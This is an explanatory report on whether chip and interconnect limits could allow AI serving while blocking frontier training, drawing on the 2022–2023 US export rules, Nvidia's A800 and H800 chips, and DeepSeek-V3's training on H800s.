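# Inference-only hardware and interconnect limits: permitting AI serving while preventing frontier training

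## How serving and training a large model use hardware differently

Inference-only hardware and interconnect limits are meant to let a company or state run existing artificial intelligence (AI) models for users while denying it the means to train new frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. An inference-only chip would be good at answering requests and bad at training. An interconnect limit would leave the chip unchanged and restrict the data that can pass between groups of chips, on the theory that training needs far more of that traffic than serving does. Researchers have proposed both as tools for verifying international agreements on AI, and the United States' 2022 export rule included a cap on the speed of links between chips.

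Whether inference-only hardware or interconnect limits can work depends on how much training and serving differ in what they need from hardware. A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training changes the weights, while inference, or serving, runs the finished model to answer requests without changing them. Companies mostly do both on the same kinds of chip.

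### What an accelerator can do

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. It performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It has 80 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor, which holds the model while it runs. It moves 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second between that memory and its arithmetic units. These figures come from Patel and Singh's survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

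Dividing the chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives about 295 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits a task that performs fewer operations than that on each byte it fetches, while arithmetic speed limits a task that performs more. Engineers call this the roofline model and write a task's maximum speed as min(*P*, *B* × *I*), where *P* is the chip's peak speed, *B* its memory bandwidth and *I* the number of operations the task performs per byte.

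Bandwidth figures are easy to confuse because sources use different units and count traffic differently. Network equipment is usually rated in bits (b) and memory in bytes (B). A byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gb/s network card carries 50 GB/s. Some sources also add together the traffic going each way. For NVLink, Nvidia's link between neighbouring chips, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two-way totals of 900 GB/s for the H100 and 1,800 GB/s for the newer B200. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) gives 900 GB/s for the B200, counting one way. Both chips can therefore be listed at 900 GB/s, although the B200's links are twice as fast.

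### Serving: prefill and decode

Serving a request has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for every token. The chip also stores intermediate results for each token, known as the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all those before it. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the weights again, along with the cache.

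A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of one of Meta's Llama models, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, so it needs two H100s. Each token requires roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion operations. Two H100s at full speed could do that in 0.07 milliseconds, but they take about 21 milliseconds to fetch the weights from memory, some 300 times as long. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle for more than 99 per cent of decode. Prefill reverses the balance, because a prompt of 4,096 tokens needs nearly 0.3 seconds of arithmetic but only one 21-millisecond pass over the weights.

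Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means generating tokens for many users in the same pass so that each weight is fetched once for all of them. On the H100 figures, arithmetic on the weights would become the bottleneck at around 300 simultaneous requests. *SPAD* (2025), a design study of separate chips for the two stages, confirms that large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit, and that very short or very long prompts push prefill towards the memory limit. But every conversation needs its own cache, so memory capacity limits the batch size. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each cache takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB at 128,000. Two H100s have only 20 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about fifteen of the shorter conversations. Patel and Singh also point out that attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens, stays limited by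 memory bandwidth during decode whatever the batch size. Decode is therefore memory-bound in typical serving, but a law should not assume that it always is.

Nvidia's product line supports the rule. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but its memory is raised to 141 GB and its bandwidth to 4.8 TB/s. Paying more for a chip with no extra arithmetic speed makes sense only if much of the buyer's work is decode.

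Prefill makes it harder to build a chip that can only serve models. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as similar to training, since both process all the tokens of a sequence in parallel and both tend to be limited by the chip's arithmetic throughput. A chip with low arithmetic throughput and high bandwidth could decode well, but it would be slow to read a long document.

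### One training step

Training repeats a single cycle, often hundreds of thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text, typically 4 to 60 million tokens in recent runs, and predicts each next token. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much, and in which direction, the error would change if that weight changed. If several copies of the model have split the batch, they exchange and average their gradients, which is called gradient synchronisation. Finally, a program called the optimiser updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, compared with two for serving.

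Training also needs much more memory than serving. The breakdown below follows Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide based on more than 4,000 training experiments on up to 512 chips.

| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | Serving and training |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB | Training |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | Training |
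| Optimiser's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB | Training |
| Full training state | 16 | 1,120 GB | Training |

Some software keeps the gradients at higher precision, which brings the total to 1,400 GB. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which grow with the batch size. For serving, well-tested methods can compress the finished weights to about 4 bits each with little loss of accuracy, so the 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 GB and fits on one H100.

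An eightfold difference in memory is not much of a barrier. Fourteen H100s hold 1,120 GB, and a single server with eight H200s holds 1,128 GB, though with almost no room for activations. The owner of one server can't train such a model from scratch because it would take too long.

Most of the arithmetic in a run like this goes into pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model generates answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Generating rollouts is decode, so this phase includes a large amount of work that uses the hardware in the same way as serving.

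Patel and Singh estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Running at peak speed, which no real training run reaches, 14 H100s would take more than 14 years to do this, while 16,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak would take less than two weeks. To finish training a model before it falls behind the frontier, a developer has to divide the work among thousands of chips, and those chips have to exchange data.

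### Four ways to divide the work

How much data the chips exchange depends on how the developer splits the job among them. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists four main techniques for splitting it, which large runs usually combine. It calls a run "communication bound" when exchanging data takes longer than computing. Past that point, adding chips no longer speeds up the run proportionally.

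*Data parallelism* gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The copies exchange data only once per step, when each sends its gradients and receives the average. For 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, each copy sends at least 140 GB and receives as much. Chips can hide much of the delay by sending the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of the earlier ones. The amount of data exchanged doesn't depend on how many tokens the step covers, so a developer with slow links can process more tokens between exchanges. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo take this much further. A variant called fully sharded data parallelism divides the training state among the copies so that no chip has to hold all of it, but this increases traffic by about half.

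*Tensor parallelism* splits the weight matrices inside each layer across chips, so no chip can finish a layer without the others' partial results. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four exchanges per layer, each of which gives every chip the sum of all the partial results. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges for each portion of the batch, and the computation mostly has to wait for them. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism on their fastest links. In Hugging Face's benchmarks, extending it from one eight-chip server to two typically reduced performance by around 43 per cent.

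With *pipeline parallelism* the developer puts successive layers on different chips, as on an assembly line. Only the activations at the boundary between stages, and gradients of the same size on the way back, move between chips. A comparable move from one server to two reduced performance by only 14 per cent. Chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. With *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* portions, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful time, or about 22 per cent for 8 stages and 32 portions. This traffic is light for training but still far heavier than text. Between layers, the 70-billion-parameter Llama represents each token as 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. Identifying a token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so the activations are nearly 8,000 times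 larger.

*Expert parallelism* applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts. Each token uses just a few of them. The experts are spread across different chips, so in every such layer the token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) puts the volume of this traffic at no more than that of simple tensor parallelism, and usually well below it.

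Large models don't fit on one chip, so serving uses these techniques too, except for gradient synchronisation. A company can serve a million users from a thousand copies of a model without any copy needing to send data to another. Both training and serving can involve heavy traffic within a copy, but only training needs much traffic between copies. Interconnect limits rely mainly on this difference.

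### Scale-up and scale-out links

Data centres already have two tiers of network that roughly match this division. Scale-up links connect a group of accelerators, typically within one server or rack. Scale-out links connect many of these groups through shared switches. Each of the 72 chips in a current Nvidia rack can send 900 GB/s to the others in the rack, but only 50 GB/s to the rest of the building through a 400 Gb/s network card. Tensor parallelism normally uses the scale-up links, while data and pipeline parallelism can run over the scale-out network.

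Serving, like training, needs fast links within a group of chips. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated how fast their own mixture-of-experts model, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, could serve each user. With one expert per chip and 400 Gb/s network cards, the time spent moving data to and from experts would by itself limit each user to about 67 tokens per second. With 900 GB/s links, the limit would rise to about 1,200. The calculation is theoretical and leaves out the fixed delay of each message, which Ma and Patterson think matters more than bandwidth in decode, because decode sends many small messages. Either way, a rule that slowed the links inside a serving group would seriously harm serving, so only the links between groups are a plausible target.

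However, the size of a "group" keeps changing. Nvidia's scale-up groups have grown from 8 chips to 72, and *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* mentions plans for 1,152. Huawei connects 384. Google connects up to 9,216 of its Ironwood accelerators in one system, over links that *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) classes as scale-up. The same paper advises against defining a scale-up network by a fixed number of chips, which is sensible for engineering but makes a limit harder to draft. Fast links that once connected eight chips, enough to serve a model, may soon connect enough to do serious training without an outside network.

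### Where a limit could go

A regulator could require chipmakers to cap a chip's arithmetic speed, or the speed of its built-in links, before it leaves the factory. This would not need inspectors in data centres, but it would not affect chips already sold. A cap on arithmetic speed would slow prefill as well as training, and buyers could compensate by using more chips if the links between them were good enough. Chips are already becoming more specialised without regulation. According to Patel and Singh, the eighth generation of Google's accelerators reportedly comes in separate training and inference versions. But a chip that is better at serving may still be good enough for training.

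The limit could instead go in the network. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe pods of perhaps 128 accelerators with fast links inside and very slow links to everything else, which could carry tokens but not gradients. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that gradient traffic is about 1.5 million times token traffic before any compression. Operators could fit the equipment to existing chips, and inspectors could check it without seeing anyone's code or weights, but an operator that abandoned the agreement could remove it. The limit would also constrain legitimate serving, because many operators now run prefill and decode on separate sets of chips and send the key-value cache from one to the other. For a prompt of about 4,000 tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model, the cache is 1.3 GB, while the text itself is less than 9 kilobytes.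 Under a tight limit, both stages would have to share a pod.

The last option is to cap the number of chips joined together. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypted links that would let accelerators connect only in approved configurations, up to a maximum number. The fourteen-year estimate above suggests a cap could work, since a small cluster can hold a large model's training state and still take far too long to train it. But capping each cluster does not limit the size of a training run if clusters can pool their work. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run over ordinary long-distance connections, and conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

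## The 2022 US export rule and the A800 and H800 chips

The United States has already tried capping the speed of a chip's built-in links. In October 2022, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began to require a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China. BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, said it would presume against granting most of these licences. The rule defined a controlled chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia redesigned two products to fall below that speed threshold and sold them in China for about a year, until BIS rewrote the definition.

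### A test with two conditions

The rule created a new export classification, 3A090. It covered only chips that both had a computing-power score of at least 4,800 and could transfer at least 600 GB/s to and from other chips.

The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips often perform twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so the score is about the same at every precision. For example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both give a score of 4,800. If the scores differ, the highest one applies. Exporters had to use the peak speeds in the manufacturer's brochures.

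The rule counted the transfer rate as the total across all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions. It excluded traffic to volatile memory, which includes high-bandwidth memory. The rule therefore set no limit on memory bandwidth, which usually determines how fast a chip can decode. The condition also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a manufacturer could not have avoided it with a software setting that buyers could undo.

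Nvidia knew the outline of the test before BIS published it. According to a company filing that Shacknews reproduced in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the government wrote to Nvidia on 26 August 2022 imposing a licence requirement on the A100 and the forthcoming H100. It also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip transfer. BIS released the full rule on 7 October, and its chip controls took effect on 21 October.

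### The purpose BIS gave

BIS wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and surveillance. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the text of an industry briefing, described the broader aim as keeping as large a technological lead as possible. Kendler also told exporters that BIS had drawn the controls narrowly to limit the effect on ordinary commerce, and had based them on the technical parameters of chips, not on a definition of AI. A test that requires chips to meet both of two conditions covers fewer chips than either condition would alone, which is consistent with the aim of keeping the controls narrow.

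Several of the uses that worried BIS, such as faster military decisions, signals intelligence and the surveillance of citizens, involve running finished models. The 2022 rule's stated purpose therefore doesn't support reading the bandwidth condition as an attempt to stop training while sparing inference, even though training needs more traffic between chips. The rule is useful evidence about what a bandwidth threshold does to chips, but it was not designed to allow inference while preventing training, and it would be unfair to judge BIS's intentions by that standard.

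### How the A800 and H800 passed

The A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. It transfers 600 GB/s, exactly the second threshold, so it met both conditions. The H100 was well above both thresholds.

| Chip | Computing-power score | Transfer rate, both directions | Controlled under the 2022 test? |
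|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |

Reuters reported on the A800 a month after the rule came out, in Lee's *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (2022). Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* relayed reports that the A800's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or nearly the same.

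When the H800 followed, Nvidia declined to give its exact specifications, and early press figures were rough. Data Center Dynamics put its transfer rate at around 300 GB/s. DeepSeek's engineers, who used the chip, later gave the rate as 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s.

The table also shows why Nvidia cut bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. To get the H100's score below 4,800, Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's arithmetic speed by about 70 per cent, whereas slowing the links let it keep all of that speed. The choice mattered little for the A100, because a 4 per cent cut in arithmetic speed would have been enough.

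### What the slower links changed

The A800 and H800 had slower NVLink, the connection between chips inside a server. Two A800s or two H800s could exchange 200 GB/s in each direction, compared with 300 GB/s for two A100s and 450 GB/s for two H100s. The slowed links were still four times as fast as the 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network cards that typically connect modern servers. The network between servers was unchanged. In later replies to public comments, BIS confirmed that it had never intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that they did not cover routers and switches even if their performance met the thresholds.

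The slower links therefore mattered mostly for tensor parallelism. For a rough estimate, suppose a developer splits the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section across eight chips and trains it on 4,096 tokens at a time. Each chip has to send about 117 megabytes in each of the 320 exchanges if the software uses the standard ring method. At the links' rated speed, the exchanges take about 83 milliseconds in total on H100s and 188 milliseconds on H800s. The arithmetic takes about 430 milliseconds on either chip at half of peak speed. If communication and arithmetic do not overlap, the H800 server takes about 20 per cent longer than the H100 server. An A800 server takes only about 4 per cent longer than an A100 server, because the older chips spend far longer on the arithmetic.

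These are estimates for one arrangement of the work, and good software would hide part of the delay. A developer could also reduce the traffic by using less tensor parallelism and more pipeline parallelism. Wayne Lam, an analyst whom Lee quoted, called the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together. A buyer could make up for the downgrade with more chips.

The definition of a controlled chip did not limit how many chips a buyer could connect, but a separate part of the 2022 rule restricted some large clusters. It required a licence for certain items if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defined as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. An A100 can perform about 19.5 trillion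 32-bit operations per second, based on the core count and clock speed listed in *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*, so it would take roughly 10,000 A100s or A800s in that space to reach the 32-bit threshold. As worded, the definition did not cover the same chips spread through a larger building.

### A year on the Chinese market

Only partial sales figures are available. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia sold about 29,000 A800s (plausible range 22,000 to 38,000) and 7,400 H800s (6,000 to 9,300) in the first quarter of 2023. In August 2023, Malay Mail (2023) relayed a Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year. The four companies had also reportedly ordered $4 billion of Nvidia processors for delivery in 2024, though the 2023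 rule may have stopped many of those orders.

Export controls on new chips also could not slow the interconnects in the A100s that China already had. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers acquired around 198,000 of them over two years, though it describes this as one of its least certain figures.

BIS announced the replacement rule on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 17 November. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2023) summarised. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800, applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). By then, the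 A800 had been legal to sell to China without a 3A090 licence for a year and two days, counting from the start of the original controls.

### The October 2023 replacement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the two-part definition with one that has no bandwidth condition. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the new control text doesn't contain it. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that BIS had removed the parameter Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around.

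The new definition uses two measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is close to the old score: a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. The second is performance density, which divides TPP by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic, leaving out separate memory stacks. Only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or below. For chips that companies design or market for data centres, the thresholds are:

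| Treatment | A chip qualifies with either | Or |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS for exports to China | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The A800 and H800 exceed 4,800 on TPP alone, so the speed of their links no longer matters. BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of equal combined power. The A100's logic covers about 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. A chip with half the A100's computing power on half the area would have a TPP of about 2,500 but the same density, so it would still need a full licence. A quarter-size version, with a TPP of about 1,250, would be free of the control. But CSET explains that exporters have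 to add up the chips on a circuit board, so a board carrying four of the quarter-size chips would need a licence again.

BIS's reasons concerned AI training. It had learned from press reports, public comments and intelligence that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It added the lower tier because, it argued, a sufficiently well-resourced buyer could train large AI systems on somewhat weaker chips. The calculation above is consistent with the first finding, especially for the A800. DeepSeek-V3, a large model trained on H800s, later provided direct evidence.

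BIS emphasized training much more than it had in 2022, but it still listed the deployment of military AI models among its concerns. The new measures also did not take memory bandwidth into account, which allowed Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, to be weak in arithmetic but strong at decode.

### A bad threshold or a bad measure?

One explanation for the failure is that BIS set the threshold badly. It placed both limits at or just below the A100's own figures, so Nvidia could take that chip outside the control by reducing a single specification by a third. Joining the conditions with "and" also made the control easier to avoid. The same 2022 rule used "or" for a lower tier of chips, which were subject only to much lighter anti-terrorism controls and were covered if they reached either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. If 3A090 had used "or", the A800 and H800 would have needed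 a licence from the start, but only because of their computing power, regardless of their bandwidth.

A lower bandwidth limit would have had more effect. A limit of 100 GB/s, counting both directions, would have made links inside a server no faster than a 400 Gb/s network card. Based on Hugging Face's benchmarks, this could reduce the performance of tensor parallelism by about 40 per cent. That would seriously hinder training, even if developers recovered part of the loss by dividing the work differently.

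A stricter bandwidth limit would have slowed serving as well as training, which is the basis for the argument that no per-chip bandwidth threshold can separate the two uses. Prefill is a forward pass, with half of training's exchanges per layer but only a third of its arithmetic, so slower links lengthen it more. In the eight-chip example, moving from H100s to H800s lengthens prefill by about 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for training. Decode of large mixture-of-experts models also needs fast links, as DeepSeek's calculation of serving speeds showed. A limit strict enough to ruin training inside the server would also make the chip poor at serving large models, so a regulator might as well cap computing power instead.

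A per-chip limit also controls the wrong quantity, because training speed depends on how many chips a developer can connect and on the network between them, neither of which appears on a chip's specification sheet. The 2022 rule limited total bandwidth across all of a chip's inputs and outputs, so Nvidia could choose which links to slow.

The second explanation is more convincing if the aim is to permit serving and prevent training. It is consistent with BIS's decision in 2023 to drop the 600 GB/s threshold rather than lower it, though a regulator that only wanted to restrict powerful chips also had good reason to drop it. The argument does not apply to limits on traffic between pods, which would slow the links between pods and leave those inside them fast. The A800 and H800 instead had slower links inside the server, where serving needs speed, and ordinary links outside it, where gradient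 synchronisation takes place.

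## DeepSeek-V3, a large model trained on H800s

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model trained on 2,048 H800s. In DeepSeek's own tests it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time. The run is therefore evidence against limits on the links between chips. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the H800's slower links hampered DeepSeek, and on how much further a regulator could have reduced their speed.

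### The run

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. On 2,048 chips, pretraining would take 54 days. Zhao and colleagues measured a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the cluster, which also works out to 54 days.

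DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes the cost of earlier research and trial experiments.

Two thousand chips were enough largely because V3 needed little arithmetic for its size. At six operations per active weight per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. This saving was unrelated to the H800's links, but it made them more important because tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts.

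### Working around the slower links

Inside each server, the chips training V3 communicated over NVLink, which delivered about 160 of its rated 200 GB/s in each direction. Between servers, they used InfiniBand, a type of fast data-centre network. Each chip had its own InfiniBand card, which delivered a little over 40 of its rated 50 GB/s. V3's engineers divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. A full set of experts therefore took up 1,024 chips, and the 2,048-chip cluster held two copies of each expert.

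DeepSeek trained the model without tensor parallelism because it was inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. Without it, each chip has to hold whole weight matrices, so the engineers needed to save memory elsewhere. They recomputed some activations during the backward pass instead of storing them, and kept the optimiser's running averages at 16 bits instead of 32. DeepSeek still used tensor parallelism for serving, across groups of four chips, to respond quickly.

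DeepSeek also changed the model itself to reduce network traffic. Each expert layer in V3 has 256 experts to choose from, 32 on each of eight servers, and every token uses eight of them. If those eight were all on different servers, the token's activations would cross the network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to four servers. The model scores every expert for the token. The software then adds up the two highest scores on each server, keeps the four servers with the highest sums, and picks the eight best experts on those servers. It sends the token once to each chosen server, where NVLink carries it to the right chips, which halves the network traffic in the worst case.

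NVLink's practical speed was 3.2 times the network's rated speed, so a server could pass each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts before NVLink became the bottleneck. V3 sent each token to eight experts on four servers, an average of two per server. NVLink, which Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the export rule, therefore had spare capacity, and the network between servers was the tighter constraint.

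Even so, communication took about as long as computation, so a chip that did them in turn would have spent about half its time waiting. To avoid this, DeepSeek used a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one portion of the batch with the backward pass of another. While one portion's tokens cross the network, the chip computes on the other. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the expert and pipeline traffic as fully hidden within these pairs.

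DualPipe also feeds portions in from both ends of the pipeline, which shortens the idle time while it fills and drains. With *p* stages, a common schedule leaves each chip idle for (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B*), where *F* and *B* are the times for one portion's forward and backward passes. DualPipe's idle time is (*p*/2 − 1)(*FB* + *B* − 3*W*), where *FB* is the time for an overlapped pair and *W* is the time for the part of the backward pass that computes the weights' gradients. If *B* is twice *F*, *W* equals *F*, and an overlapped pair takes 3*F*, the idle time with 16 stages falls from 45*F* to 14*F*. DualPipe requires the cluster to store two copies of the parameters.

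Moving data also takes processing power. The H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, its computing units, and DeepSeek used up to 20 of them for communication during training. These units passed tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. The engineers wrote the communication code partly in low-level instructions for Nvidia's chips so that it would interfere less with computation running at the same time.

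Finally, V3 did most of its matrix multiplication on 8-bit numbers, which is in theory twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range of values, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. The H800 also kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. To reduce these errors, the software regularly moved partial sums to units that add at 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error in a 16-bit run.

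The 8-bit format helped arithmetic more than communication. Tokens went to the experts at 8 bits, but the results came back at 16, so forward-pass traffic fell by a quarter, while matrix arithmetic could run twice as fast. By itself, the change would have made communication a larger share of the work. The format is better understood as a way to get more out of any chip of that generation, including an unrestricted H100.

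### What the workarounds cost

The 20 multiprocessors that moved data make up 15 per cent of the chip, and their matrix circuits did nothing useful during that time. Pipeline idle time took up about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step. Zhao and colleagues put the chips' useful work at 39 to 44 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the operations in attention. That would be respectable for a 16-bit run, but most of V3's matrix arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and the chips achieved about a fifth of that peak. Without a matching run on H100s, nobody can say how much of the shortfall came from the H800s' slower links.

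The engineering effort is harder to quantify. DeepSeek wrote its own training framework and communication code from scratch, and the routing rule made the communication code more complicated because the code had to manage two networks of different speeds. The team also devised a more compact number format for activations in transit and found it accurate, but dropped it because encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100 per cent to the communication time. A company without engineers of this calibre would have been held back more by the same chips, at least until DeepSeek published much of its code.

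Both papers include requests to hardware makers. DeepSeek wanted a separate processor to handle communication, so that the chip's main units could go back to computing. It also asked for more precise 8-bit addition, built-in support for block-by-block scaling, and a way for software to treat the links inside a server and the network between servers as one system. Unifying the two would blur the boundary that interconnect limits depend on.

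### Which chips DeepSeek had, and what it used in 2026

DeepSeek's account of V3 covers only the cluster for that model, not every chip the company could use. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over two thousand. If so, supply restrictions limited DeepSeek in a way its software could not fix.

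Outside evidence partly supports DeepSeek's account. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Will DePue in November 2026, uses traces of a model's random starting values in its released weights to search for the hardware that would have generated them. V3 matches Nvidia's Hopper generation, but the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same trace, so the analysis can't confirm that the chips were H800s. Its separate estimate of the cluster's size, 2,000 to 2,500 chips, agrees with DeepSeek's figure.

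The sharper dispute is about V4, which DeepSeek released in preview in April 2026. According to an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie, some accounts alleged that DeepSeek had trained it on thousands of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that smugglers had dismantled in third countries and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that "such smuggling seems farfetched". Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

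Unemployment Labs found that the starting weights of both V4 models match those created on Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. This is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to such chips. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained the models on them, and it doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The finding is also compatible with Huawei's statement, since a developer can create the starting weights on one kind of chip and do part of the training on another.

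Huawei's role is clearer in serving than in training. Huawei said all its Ascend systems could run V4, while the South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. That may be changing. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, writes that a group including Huawei reported post-training V4-Pro, the larger model, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, though this was not DeepSeek's own run. In September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main software libraries, and Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek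 V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950.

### Halving bandwidth and cutting it a thousandfold

V3 does show that a capable developer can design around a cut of slightly more than half in the bandwidth between neighbouring chips. DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), helps explain why. In V4-Pro's expert layers, sending a token to one expert and back takes 3*h* bytes of traffic, and the expert performs 6*hd* operations on it, where *h* is the length of the list of numbers representing the token and *d*, the expert's internal width, is 3,072. That is 2*d*, or 6,144, operations per byte, so each GB/s of bandwidth is enough to hide the communication behind about 6.1 trillion operations per second of computation. Bandwidth above that level adds almost nothing, so a regulator can remove it without slowing the run. DeepSeek advised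 chipmakers to aim for this balance instead of always adding bandwidth.

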